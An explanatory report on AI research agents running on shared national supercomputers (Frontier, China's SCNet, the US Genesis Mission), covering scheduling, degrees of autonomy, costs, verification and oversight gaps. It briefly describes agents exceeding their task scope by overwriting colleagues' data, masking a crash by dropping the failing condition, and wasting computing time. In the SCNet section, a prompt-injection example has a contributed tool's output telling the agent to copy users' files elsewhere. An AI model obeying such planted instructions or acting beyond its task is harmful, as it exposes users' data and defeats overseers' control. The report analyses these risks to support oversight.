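# Autonomous AI research agents on national supercomputers: what they can do and what oversight they need

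## How a shared supercomputer works and what an AI agent does on it

AI research agents are language models that use software tools to carry out computational studies. They plan a calculation, submit it to a computer, read the output and write up the result, with little human attention in between. Since late 2025, governments including those of China and the United States have connected such agents to national supercomputers, which are publicly funded and shared by many research groups. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these machines' queues, entry computers and shared storage are largely set up for people who work intermittently and submit a modest number of jobs.

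### How users share the machine

A supercomputer consists of many linked computers, called nodes, and computation on such a machine is usually called high-performance computing (HPC). To run a large program, a user submits a request, called a job, that states the program, the number of nodes and the longest time it may run. The job waits until enough nodes are free. Frontier, which has more than 9,000 compute nodes, works this way. It belongs to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), a US Department of Energy centre in Tennessee.

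To use Frontier, a research group applies for a project, and if the reviewers approve it, OLCF grants the project an allocation of computing time. Large allocations come through two yearly competitions, INCITE and ALCC. Smaller ones come through Director's Discretion, which takes applications all year. Computing time is measured in node-hours, and one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. A typical discretionary project receives 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, according to OLCF's guide for newcomers, *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* Each researcher then applies for a user account, which the head of the project must approve. Through that account, the researcher can use the project's computing time and open its shared files.

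Users connect to Frontier through one of 17 login nodes, which are computers for editing files, compiling programs and submitting jobs. Many people use each login node at once, so OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* tells users never to run parallel programs there and warns that the centre may kill disruptive processes without notice. The main computation happens on the compute nodes. Both kinds of node read and write the same file system, where each project has a common folder that all its members can change.

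A program called the scheduler, which on Frontier is Slurm, queues jobs and decides when and where each one runs. A job's priority depends mainly on how long it has waited, but centres adjust it. OLCF has a mandate to favour very large jobs, so it treats a job of more than 5,644 nodes as if it had already waited eight days. While a large job waits for enough free nodes, small jobs can run on the idle ones, which is called backfilling. Every job also has a time limit. In Frontier's ordinary queue, the limit is two hours for jobs of up to 91 nodes and twelve hours for jobs of 184 nodes or more. A separate "extended" queue allows jobs of up to 64 nodes to run for up to 24 hours, but each user can run only one at a time.

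### What makes a program an agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory and permissions. On a supercomputer, the tools may be the same commands a human user types, or a much narrower set, such as one function to submit a job and another to check its status.

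What a model achieves depends a good deal on its harness, the software around it. In *ChatAtom*, Mohanty, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on eight requests for simulations of atoms. When prompted directly, the models wrote scripts that ran in 92 of 144 attempts, compared with 132 when they worked inside the group's harness, also called ChatAtom. On the three tasks with published reference values, the harness raised the number of correct results from 25 to 50 out of 54. The developers ran these tests themselves on a small set of prompts, but they used the same models in both conditions, so the gain came from the harness. The harness also determines whether an agent can submit a job without asking anyone.

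Scientists automated their work on supercomputers long before language models. A conventional scientific workflow is usually a chart of tasks, with arrows showing which tasks must wait for others. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes the typical chart as static, meaning that its developers define all of it before anything runs. Some workflow software is more flexible. Parsl can build the chart during the run, and Colmena uses machine learning to choose the next simulation based on earlier results. Even with these tools, as Zheng and colleagues note, programmers write the decision logic in advance.

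Unlike a workflow, an agent does not follow a complete rule written in advance. If the computed pressure in a simulation fluctuates too much, a workflow might be instructed to double the running time whenever the fluctuation exceeds two per cent. A reviewer can read that instruction beforehand and object to it. An agent that reads the same output may lengthen the run, enlarge the simulated sample, change the physical model or conclude that the noise does not matter. A reviewer can approve the agent's plan in advance and read its log afterwards, but cannot inspect the whole sequence of steps before it happens.

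Many systems mix the two approaches. In ChatAtom, an agent talks to the user and chooses what to do next, but scripts are written and checked in a fixed sequence.

### One task from request to report

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find how the pressure of aluminium changes with temperature at fixed volume. The standard tool is molecular dynamics, which computes the motion of every atom in a small sample over many tiny time steps, often with a program called LAMMPS. Two systems from US national laboratories handle such tasks. One is ChatAtom, from Argonne and Sandia, and *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, an agent from Los Alamos.

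The agent first turns the user's request into a plan that sets the sample size, the temperatures, the length of each run and how often to record the atoms. ChatAtom shows the user this plan and writes no script until the user accepts it. This check is useful because a short request leaves many choices to the agent. When Somasundaram and colleagues asked their agent for the thermal expansion of aluminium, it picked a narrower temperature range than the reference calculation. When they asked for the structure of the liquid at varying temperature, it simulated only temperatures above 1,000 K. Neither result was wrong, but a user who wanted the rest of the range would have had to rerun the study.

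The plan also names an interatomic potential, the formula the program uses to compute the forces between atoms. Choosing one takes some expertise, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists 101 for copper alone. The Los Alamos agent makes a separate model call to summarise how useful each potential is, then another to choose one, and it writes down its reason for people to read. For one copper task it chose a potential from 2001, while another group's agent, given the same prompt, chose one from 1986. Both suit copper, but the developers of the 2001 potential had fitted it to more data and tested it on the deformed states that the task involved. Any errors in the potential carry over to the pressure curve, and a reader can't detect them from the curve alone.

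ChatAtom next writes the input file, the script that tells LAMMPS what to do. One model call drafts the script and another checks it against a fixed list of rules, for example that the atoms' starting speeds must match the intended temperature. This cycle runs at most three times. The user then sees the script and can edit it. A careful user or a well-designed harness would add a dry run at this point, which checks the inputs and settings before the full computation. Frontier has a debug service for short test jobs, with raised priority and a limit of one job per user.

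The agent then writes the resource request, which specifies how many nodes the job needs, for how long, and which project to charge. If it asks for too little time, the scheduler kills the job before it finishes. If it asks for too many nodes, OLCF still charges the project for all of them, however little of each one the job uses. ChatAtom fills in a fixed template for this request and submits nothing until the user approves it.

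After the agent submits a job, the scheduler returns a job number and the agent waits, perhaps for days. The agent can check the job's status. Its user and the centre's staff can too, and they can also hold or cancel the job with a single command. But staff may not know whether an agent or a person submitted the job, because agents generally work under their users' accounts. Zheng and colleagues therefore had to infer from other traces which activity came from agents and which from people.

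If the job crashes, the Los Alamos agent gives a second model all the earlier scripts and their error messages, asks for a corrected script and runs it. The agent repeats this until the simulation succeeds or the agent reaches a limit set by the user. The agent therefore decides what counts as a repair. A shorter time step might fix the crash properly, whereas leaving out the temperature at which it occurred would only hide it. The Los Alamos software highlights each edit so that a person comparing the scripts can see the difference.

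*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), which also tested agents on LAMMPS, separates loud errors, such as crashes, from silent ones, where the program runs to the end but produces a wrong number. The paper's agent submitted only scripts with valid syntax, so the remaining faults were either silent or appeared during the run. In a baseline test, every failed script misused the same option, and the error was silent.

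In the analysis, the agent decides which part of each run to discard as warm-up, averages the rest and fits a line through the pressures. The result can be wrong even when its stated uncertainty is small. When Somasundaram and colleagues used a short prompt to ask their agent for the melting temperature of aluminium, it gave 868 K, with a stated uncertainty of 5 K. Their reference software, using the same potential, gave 934 K with an uncertainty of 20 K. They attributed the difference to the model's lack of knowledge of the reference method, in which solid and liquid coexist in one sample. After they explained that method, the agent gave a melting point between 947 and 950 K, which agrees with the reference. The first answer came with no warning and looked more precise than the reference, so the error became clear only through comparison with an independent calculation.

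The agent's last step is to write the report, with a graph and a few paragraphs of text. A reader can check it only with a provenance record, a log that links the result to the code, inputs, job and decisions that produced it. ChatAtom keeps a dated folder for each run with the script, the log and the recorded motion of the atoms. Agents that work through ordinary commands have no natural point at which to make such a record, according to Zheng and colleagues. A reviewer may then be unable to tell the run that produced the published number from the abandoned variants.

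### What a mistake costs

OLCF computes the charge for a job as the number of nodes requested times the hours that the job actually ran. A large version of the aluminium study that occupies 64 nodes for 12 hours therefore costs

64 × 12 = 768 node-hours.

Suppose the script contains a silent error. The agent mistakes the odd pressures for noise and resubmits the job ten times, each time for the full 12 hours. The resubmissions use 7,680 node-hours, between 38 and 51 per cent of a typical discretionary allocation on Frontier. If each job had crashed after five minutes, the ten resubmissions would have used about 53 node-hours. OLCF does charge for jobs that fail through the user's own program, but a job that crashes early uses far less of the allocation than one that runs to the end with an error.

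The queue slows such a series down. On Frontier, a 12-hour job on 64 nodes can run only in the extended queue, which runs one job at a time for each user, so the ten jobs need at least five days. The centre updates its usage figures daily, so a colleague who checked them would have several chances to notice the series. A project that has used up its allocation can still run jobs at OLCF, but with a priority penalty equal to 30 days of waiting, or 365 days once its usage passes 125 per cent of the allocation.

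### Four degrees of autonomy

How far such a series can go depends on what the agent needs permission for. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person approves every command, even to read a file or check the queue. In theory this gives the most control, but it is hard to sustain. Agents on a Harvard cluster issued commands about twenty times as fast as people, and a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands will probably stop reading them.

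At the next level, the agent can inspect and edit files freely, but a person must approve every job before it uses computing time. ChatAtom works this way for single simulations and also requires approval of the plan. In the example above, the researcher would get a new request after every 768 node-hours and would have to wonder why the same job kept returning for approval.

The third degree needs approval for the plan only. One example is ChatAtom's campaigns, which are series of runs in which the agent picks each new set of conditions from the earlier results. The user approves the goal, the permitted range of each setting and a template script, and the loop then runs alone. It stops after a set number of runs, on reaching a target, or after three failed runs in a row. The last rule catches repeated crashes, but a run that finishes with a wrong number presumably does not count as failed,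 so only the cap on the number of runs would limit how long such errors continue.

At the highest degree of autonomy, nobody approves anything until the report arrives. The Los Alamos agent can work this way from a single prompt, though its user may interrupt it. Experience at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that this degree is unsuitable for costly work. Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, report that their first fully autonomous agents wasted computing time on poorly conceived runs, and that they then added human approval for major decisions. They give no figure for the wasted time, so this is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement.

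### Three questions for every case

Three questions apply to an agent on a shared machine, however autonomous it is. One is whether its result is right. A completed job is poor evidence that it is, as the melting temperature example showed. The best judges are people who know the physics or can repeat the calculation by other means.

Another is whether the agent uses the machine fairly. Schedulers exist partly to keep use fair. The University of Virginia (UVA), for example, says its scheduler follows a policy meant to balance users' competing needs. But node-hours measure only part of an agent's effect on other users. Constant queries to the scheduler or searches through the shared file system can slow everybody down without counting towards any project's recorded usage. The centre's staff can see that load, but the agent's user mostly cannot.

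An agent's work also has to be checked for whether it stayed within its task. OLCF requires all work on its computers to fall within the scope of the approved project, but a single task is usually much smaller than a project. A task's scope is the files, programs and computing time it needs. For the aluminium study, that might be one folder, one program and 768 node-hours, whereas the researcher's account also gives access to the project's common folder and the rest of its allocation. An agent could compute the pressure curve correctly, using a modest number of node-hours, and still overwrite a colleague's data. Detecting that would require a log of what the agent did, because the overwriting would not show up in the curve or the node-hours charged.

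## The research agent on China's national supercomputing network

On 23 December 2025, China's national supercomputing network (SCNet) unveiled an AI agent for scientific computing at an event in Tianjin. A user types a request in ordinary language. According to Xinhua's *China launches scientific-computing agent for supercomputing network* (2025), the agent then splits the task into steps, schedules computing time, runs simulation packages, analyses the results and writes a report. At launch it covered nearly 100 common types of scientific computation and could draw on more than 120 field-specific knowledge bases. Xinhua also reported that the agent took about an hour to do tasks that used to take a whole day.

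Xinhua, the state news agency, took these details from the official newspaper China Science Daily. Searches found neither the newspaper's original article nor SCNet's own Chinese documentation of the agent. The public account of the agent therefore rests on news reports, many of which repeat statements by people who work for the network or supply its hardware.

### The network behind the agent

SCNet gives users access to computing centres through one website. By October 2026 it linked more than 30 centres in 14 provinces and had nearly 1.8 million registered users, as Zhao 赵 (2026) reported in the China Science Daily article *国家超算互联网十大前沿应用在深发布*.

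The SCNet consortium (超算互联网联合体), which is building the network, formed under the guidance of China's science and industry ministries. *超算互联网白皮书* (2024), its white paper, describes its purpose. China's supercomputers had topped the world ranking eleven times, but foreign restrictions threatened further progress in hardware, so the consortium wanted China to lead in what people do with the machines instead. It also wanted the network to pay for itself, through cooperation between the centres that supply computing, the companies that run services and the developers who write applications. An agent suits that plan because scientists who can't operate a supercomputer themselves could become customers.

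Much of the information about the agent comes from Sugon, which makes the processors at SCNet's largest site. At the launch, Cao Zhennan, whom the press introduced as deputy director of a research centre for high-performance computers, praised AI for changing how research is organised. He is also a vice-president of Sugon, according to Li 李 (2026), in *智惠万象 算网筑基 超级科学计算智能体生态发展论坛在郑州举行*. His and his colleagues' statements are good evidence of what the network offers, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

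### How a request becomes a job

In September 2026, Jiang Dandong, another Sugon vice-president, gave the example of a user asking the system to work out a car's drag coefficient. The system breaks the request down, finds computing power, solves the problem and produces what Jiang called a highly credible report (Zhao 赵, 2026, *“大国重器”从专业工具走向“人人可用”*).

A drag calculation needs more information than that request contains. Someone has to supply the car's shape and speed and decide whether the wheels turn, how finely to divide the surrounding air into cells, and how to approximate turbulence. A poor choice can make the result wrong without any warning. Zhao does not report whether the agent asks the user about such choices or makes them itself.

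The next stage is submitting the job. SCNet's *HPC Service* page lets users do this by typed command, through a graphical interface or from a template. SCNet's user guides cover Slurm, the scheduler that Frontier also uses. A software layer hides the differences between the centres' machines. The agent probably uses one of these submission methods, in which case staff may be unable to tell its jobs from a person's.

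It is unclear which language model makes the agent's decisions. CGTN Japanese, in *中国最大規模の科学向けインテリジェント計算クラスターが運用を開始*, reported in April 2026 that the agent "calls models" as part of its work, and that the network's main site hosted over 1,000 open-source language models. By October it hosted 1,900. One addition was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which SCNet began to offer in August with a harness called DeepSeekHarness, according to Internet Info Agency's *National Supercomputing Internet Launches DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 and DeepSeekHarness Agent Framework* (2026). But none of these reports says that the network's own agent runs on a model offered to users. The launch coverage also doesn't name any simulation software that the agent can run, though SCNet offers more than 1,000 applications.

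Much more is public about CalcGo, a materials research agent that the Chinese research-services firm Ceshigou (测试狗) launched with SCNet. According to Zhao 赵 (2026) in *CalcGo计算智能体上线国家超算互联网*, the user types a question about an experiment. CalcGo then works out what the user wants, builds a model of the atomic structure, arranges the calculations, submits and monitors the jobs, processes the output and writes a report as a web page. The calculations use density functional theory (DFT), which estimates a material's energy from the distribution of its electrons. Ceshigou built its own rules for this work into a standard workflow, including how to cut a surface from a crystal, where to look for sites a molecule can attach to, and how to check that a calculation has converged. CalcGo is therefore closer to ChatAtom, which uses a fixed sequence for scripts, than to an agent that improvises every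 step.

Zhao also reports one test, in which CalcGo compared iron, cobalt, nickel, copper and manganese as catalysts for producing hydrogen. Each catalyst was a single metal atom in a gap in a sheet of graphene. A good catalyst binds hydrogen neither too tightly nor too loosely, so the free energy of binding should be close to zero. Cobalt came out best, at +0.169 electronvolts. The test shows that CalcGo can complete the whole sequence, but Zhao mentions no comparison with an experiment, a published value or a specialist's own calculation that would confirm the ranking. The number also depends on settings such as the approximation for how electrons interact, and a chemist would need those settings to repeat the work.

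### Who can use it

SCNet is far more open than Frontier, which admits only members of approved projects. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) lists university researchers, institutes and small companies among those with access. Since July 2026, new users who register have been able to claim a free package of 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens and 500 gigabytes of storage, according to Zhao 赵 (2026), in *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！*. A card-hour is one hour on one accelerator card, a processor specialised for AI and similar calculations, and tokens are the pieces of text that providers count to measure language model use. Users earn another 20 card-hours for each friend they refer, up to 1,000. The network also let users try its agents free for a limited period.

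These offers make it easy for a student to start, so some users will have little experience to draw on when judging an agent's report. The number of people who have used the agent is unknown. At the launch, the South China Morning Post wrote of "more than a thousand potential institutional users", but that is the number of organisations with access to the network.

Researchers outside China may come across SCNet.AI, a similarly named service. Its press release, *Putting Scientific Research Agents Within Reach* (2026), offered new users worldwide 100 GPU-hours, 100 CPU core-hours and 10 million tokens. It is unclear from the release whether the national network runs the service.

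### The claim about human oversight

The South China Morning Post, citing China Science Daily, wrote that the agent works "with no need for constant human oversight". The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the article as *China launches super-powered AI science system*, with a picture caption that makes the stronger claim that the network is "designed to run without human oversight".

Xinhua summarised the same China Science Daily report but included neither phrase, writing only that the agent performs the steps automatically. Its summary is a few paragraphs long, so it may have left out a remark about oversight from the original. Alternatively, the Post's reporters may have inferred the remark from the word "automatically".

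Even if the Post's sentence is accurate, it shows little about who controls the agent, because it would also be true of ChatAtom, which still waits for its user's approval at set points. The sentence rules out only the lowest degree of autonomy. The caption would show much more if it were accurate, but nothing in the article supports it.

### What "a day to an hour" measured

Neither Xinhua nor The Star names a task behind the claim that a day's work now takes an hour. They don't report who did the original work, how many tasks the comparison covered or whether anyone checked the results. "A day" could also mean eight working hours or twenty-four, so the claimed speed-up could be eightfold or 24-fold.

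A simulation that takes three hours on a given set of processors will take three hours, plus time in the queue, whether a person or an agent submits it. The claimed time saving is most plausible for tasks in which a person spends most of the day preparing files, looking up settings and drawing graphs, and the computation is short. The claim would also hold if the agent used many more processors than the person had, but the hardware would then account for part of the saving. Four months after the launch, CGTN Japanese described the time saving as what the network expected, not what it had measured.

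A useful test would compare the agent with experienced users on the same tasks, with the same processors and queue. It would measure the time people spend correcting the agent, and specialists would judge the results without knowing which reports came from the agent. No published evaluation of this kind turned up for SCNet's agent.

The closest independent evidence is about other systems. In *多智能体在物理材料计算领域的应用*, Wu 吴, Lu 卢 and Gao 高 (2026), three physicists at Renmin University, reviewed groups of cooperating agents for materials research, including VASPilot and PhysAgent, and tried existing systems themselves. They concluded that such agents can make calculations more efficient and easier to reproduce, but found weaknesses in how the agents divide up computing resources and in the physical consistency of their results. SCNet's agent does similar work, so an evaluation should look for both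 weaknesses.

### The Zhengzhou cluster

The network's hardware has grown quickly since the launch, mostly at a computing centre in Zhengzhou, Henan province, that SCNet calls its core node. The centre started trial operation in early February 2026 with 30,000 of Sugon's accelerator chips and had 60,000 by mid-April, as Chik reported in *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months*. It opened officially on 9 July with about 100,000 cards. The whole network then had more than 3.5 million conventional processor cores and 250,000 GPU cards, according to Wu (2026), in *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou*.

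In October the network presented ten applications from the Zhengzhou site. One simulated the evolution of the universe with 4 trillion dark matter particles. Another computed a global weather forecast at kilometre scale within an hour. Most of the large runs used between 40,000 and 90,000 cards. In September Jiang had cited simulation records from the same site as products of a "new engine" of discovery, which he said included the agents. But Zhao, reporting on the ten applications, credited research teams and described months of work to move their programs to Chinese hardware and tune them. He did not mention any role for agents. The ten results are evidence of what experts can do with the hardware.

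Use of the network has also grown. It handles more than 300,000 jobs on an average day and has handled over a million on its busiest, according to *国家スパコンインターネット、1日平均ジョブ数が30万件突破* (People's Daily Online, Japanese edition [人民網日本語版], 2026). The share of these jobs that come from agents is not public. It would show whether researchers rely on the agents for real work or only try them out, and how much load the agents put on the shared machines.

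### Agents and tools from outside

SCNet plans to have outside developers build some of its agents, and announced a programme for them at a forum in Zhengzhou on 9 July. The programme opened formally at a Shanghai conference on 17 July and runs for six months. Yicai Global (2026) reported that universities, research institutes, independent developers and companies' research teams could contribute agents, research models and MCP tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting programs to a language model so that an agent can use them. Nearly 300 developers had joined by 21 August.

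*单月近300人加入，共建“生成即验证”AI4S算力底座* (Zhao 赵, 2026) reports a talk that month in which Lü Zhuoheng, the chief technology officer of Sugon's computing-services business, explained how users build an agent on the platform. The user describes a need, and the platform drafts a plan. Suitable components are then sought among those already on the platform, and any tools the agent needs are built. The last step, verification, is part of building the agent. AI systems produce scientific results much faster than people can check them, and Lü presented built-in verification as an answer to this problem.

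It is less clear what the verification involves, since Zhao names no test, pass mark or reviewer. A check at this stage could show that an agent runs and gives a sensible answer to an example, but it could hardly show that the agent will give correct answers to later users, whose materials or machines may differ from the example.

Contributed tools also need a security check, because a tool could pass a test of its scientific output and still contain hidden instructions. For example, the developer of a tool that looks up material properties could hide a sentence in its output telling the agent to copy the user's files to another address. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent may mistake the sentence for an instruction from its user. An agent with access to files and a network connection could then act on it. To catch this, a reviewer would have to read the tool's code and watch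 what it sends and receives. None of the reports on the programme describes such a review or names anyone responsible for removing a harmful tool.

The size of the collection makes the omission more serious. In August the platform had over 17,000 skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, along with more than 13,000 MCP tools and 500 agents. Reviewing the MCP tools alone, at one hour each, would take one person more than six years of full-time work. In September, Zhao put the number of agents lower, at over 400. SCNet may have removed some or counted them differently, but the reports contain no explanation.

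### Approvals, spending, logs and data

The reports on SCNet's own agent do not mention any point at which a user must approve a plan or a job. Zhao describes a CalcGo user entering a question and receiving a report. Taken literally, that is the highest of the four degrees of autonomy, although a short news article could easily leave out a confirmation button. The reports also do not explain how a user or a centre's staff can stop the agent during a task. Staff could presumably cancel its jobs through Slurm, but that would not prevent the agent from submitting more.

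SCNet offers billing and team-management tools that groups can use to organise their own use, but whether a group can set a spending limit for one agent or one task is not explained. The free package of 200 card-hours may act as a limit for newcomers. A job on 8 cards for 12 hours uses 96 card-hours, so an agent that kept repeating it would use up the package during the third run. This protects the user only if the platform then stops the job instead of charging for the rest, and Zhao does not report which it does. A research group with a large paid balance could lose far more.

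The only published detail about records concerns CalcGo, which produces provenance data with each result. Zhao writes that users can review and trace its conclusions, but does not mention whether the data cover failed jobs and abandoned settings. No description of the logs of SCNet's own agent was found.

The least public information is about how the network separates one user's data from another's while an agent is working. Li reported that a company called Ant Confidential Computing (蚂蚁密算) spoke about computing on encrypted data at the July forum, so the organisers were aware of the subject, but it is not known whether the agent uses the technique. Jiang said that half of China's leading carmakers train their driving systems or other vehicle AI on the network, so an agent that can read files outside its task could expose one firm's designs to another.

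The South China Morning Post presented the agent as a rival to the Genesis Mission, the US programme to connect AI to federal supercomputers. It also warned that AI with control of national computing networks might leak citizens' data or gain access to details of weapons. The article cites no source for these warnings and no evidence that SCNet's agent can reach classified data. The service gives free computing time to anyone who registers, so it seems unlikely to hold weapons designs.

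## AI agents in the US Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission aims to speed up US research by connecting AI to federal supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories include Oak Ridge and Argonne. The mission is building a common platform on which research teams can run many kinds of agent, whereas SCNet launched a single agent for its registered users. In September 2026, only approved teams could use the Genesis platform.

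### What the executive order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to set up and run an American Science and Security Platform. The platform must combine supercomputers, secure cloud computing, AI models for particular sciences, simulation tools, datasets, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. It must also include AI agents to test new hypotheses, automate research workflows, explore design spaces (search through possible designs for good ones) and evaluate experimental results. These tasks cover most of the steps from request to report, including judging whether a result is any good.

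The order sets no limit on how much an agent may do alone. It does not require a person to approve an agent's jobs or anyone to log its actions. The closest provision requires the department to track the provenance of the platform's first datasets and models.

Its security provisions require the platform to meet federal cybersecurity standards, protect its supply chain and follow the rules on classified information. Outside collaborators must comply with privacy and export-control law, and the Secretary must set strict common rules for their access to data, models and computers. The Secretary must also establish procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users. Vetting researchers does not settle what their agents may do once logged in.

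The order also gave the Secretary 60 days, until 23 January 2026, to submit at least 20 national challenges to the president's science adviser. The department published a list of 26 on 12 February, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). This doesn't show that the department missed the deadline, which applied to the submission rather than to publication. The order gave the Secretary 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the platform on at least one challenge, if money was available.

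The Secretary must also report to the president every year, with the first report due by 24 November 2026, on the platform's status, users, partnerships and scientific results, among other things. The required topics do not include errors, security incidents or wasted computing time, so the department could meet the requirement without disclosing how often agents went wrong.

### How the parts connect

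The whole system is called the American Science and Security Platform. Its base for unclassified research is the American Science Cloud, which links the laboratories' computers, data and instruments. In Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026), Inder Monga, the cloud's deputy project lead, explained that it is needed because the 17 laboratories and 28 user facilities have dozens of different login systems and interfaces, even though they already share a fast network. The user facilities include X-ray sources that outside scientists can book. The cloud adds a common identity system, common interfaces and software that coordinates work across sites. Work on it began in October 2025, before Trump signed the order.

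The common login matters most for agents. It saves researchers a lot of trouble, but it could also give their agents access to files and computers at many centres unless each centre keeps its own limits. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, described the login as both a technical and an administrative problem, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

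The American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* describes another part of the platform, a gateway that gives teams access to language models and MCP tools. Its chat page includes a basic agent builder. Using the chat page counts against the project's allocation, so a project leader has at least one usage figure that would rise if an agent got stuck in a loop.

According to the American Science Cloud's *AmSC November Webinar Slides*, the Transformational AI Models Consortium trains the mission's own scientific models and the cloud provides the infrastructure. New machines will add computing power. Oak Ridge has two, Lux and Discovery, which *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) links to the cloud's development. In October 2025, the department announced two more, Equinox and Solstice, for Argonne in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle.

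The automated laboratories are the last part. An agent helping a team find a better material for a fusion reactor could use one of the consortium's models to pick candidates, simulate them at Oak Ridge, send the best to a robotic laboratory and choose the next candidates from the measurements. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, calls such cycles "closed, self-reinforcing loops" (GovCIO, *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*, 2026). In such a loop, a silent error in the simulation would waste laboratory time and materials as well as node-hours, though a measurement might expose it.

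### Was the 270-day deadline met?

The best evidence is a demonstration that the department gave at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, after several delays and 30 days before the deadline. A pre-recorded video showed the platform's model gateway, simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools that users could connect to one another. "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today," Spears told the audience. FedScoop reported that some attendees were disappointed that the demonstration was not live.

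Other evidence from that summer suggests the platform was still under construction. In July the American Science Cloud website referred to "early prototypes" of its services and to what the platform would do "once deployed". In August the Department of Energy still wrote on its overview page that the mission "will build" the platform.

The department can fairly claim to have met the order's wording, since it only had to "seek to demonstrate" a capability. It is less certain that the platform was operating. A recorded video shows that the developers got the software to work at least once, under conditions they chose. FedScoop does not report that the video showed a result on any of the national challenges, and no formal declaration of initial capability was found. The evidence would have been much better if a team that had not built the platform had run it live on one named challenge, with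 specialists checking the answer.

By September, outside teams could use the platform only if they came from the first phase of the mission's awards and had approval for the model gateway, according to the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To get access, a team's leader had to fill in a questionnaire about the resources the team needed and wait for the award of an "exploratory project". The department intends to open parts of the platform to other qualified researchers and companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website.

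In November, Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told FedScoop that preparing existing datasets for AI still required a huge effort (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Teams had prepared hundreds of datasets by then. Gil also said that upgrades to scientific instruments were unfinished.

### Money, projects and users

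More than 15 federal agencies had pledged over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). By November, companies had committed another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar contributions.

The department's own awards are smaller. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI in science, including $30 million for Argonne to work on the model programme (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In July 2026 it selected 278 projects to receive about $250 million. In October it awarded another $159 million to 12 larger projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). These awards total about $730 million if no money appears in two announcements.

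Teams submitted more than 5,000 proposals, and the Department of Energy counted 297 projects at the end of the first year, so about 6 per cent succeeded. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of the 278 projects selected in July, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. In all, 342 institutions take part.

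The figure of 342 is closer to an upper limit on the institutions that could have joined the platform from that round, because the cloud's rules admitted only teams with separate approval, though GovCIO treats all 342 as having access. A count of the researchers who use the platform, or of the jobs their agents submit, would be a much better measure of the mission's progress, but no such count was found.

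The mission's growth now depends on Congress. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, pointed out that an executive order cannot itself provide new money or legal authority. FedScoop reported in November that, for the 2027 budget, both chambers rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil told FedScoop that the level of funding limits the mission's impact and that he is pressing Congress for more.

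### Commercial models and who answers for them

Commercial developers supply many of the models that agents on the platform can use. The mission's website lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its collaborators, along with chipmakers and cloud providers, and Jamison adds Anthropic. With the gateway, a researcher chooses a model, creates an access key and starts work without making a purchase. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other suppliers also sit on an industry council within the leadership of the cloud project that distributes their products, according to the American Science Cloud's *AmSC January Webinar Part2 Slides*.

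A laboratory can also install a commercial model on its own machine. In January 2025, before the mission began, OpenAI announced it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, handles the mission's classified AI work. Running a model inside a secure network keeps secret data off the company's servers, but it also makes independent review harder, because outside researchers could not read the logs of an agent working on classified problems.

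The department is also planning open-weight models, whose trained parameters other people can download and run. In August 2026 it asked researchers and companies for advice on building them (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). A laboratory could keep an unchanged copy of such a model and use it to repeat an agent's study years later, whereas a company may by then have replaced a model that runs on its own servers.

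Responsibility for the programme as a whole is fairly clear. The Secretary of Energy must carry out the order, the president's science adviser provides general leadership, and Gil directs the mission. It is harder to assign responsibility for a particular agent's mistake, because one run may involve a company's model, a laboratory's tools, a university's harness and a computer at a different laboratory. In its guidance, the Department of Energy tells project teams to confirm that each workflow has an owner before they connect data or tools, so a centre's staff at least have someone to contact.

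### The department's advice on autonomy

The same guidance advises teams to start with the lowest level of autonomy that solves their problem. An ordinary script, a single request to a model or a coding assistant may often be a better first choice than an agent. This advice is more cautious than the order's call for agents to automate research workflows.

Under the guidance, access to a model or an agent also does not by itself "authorize a data use or tool action". For example, if an agent is able to delete files in a project's shared folder, the team still needs permission before letting it do so. A written instruction to the team does not stop the agent from deleting the files. To prevent that, someone has to build the limit into the agent's credentials or harness.

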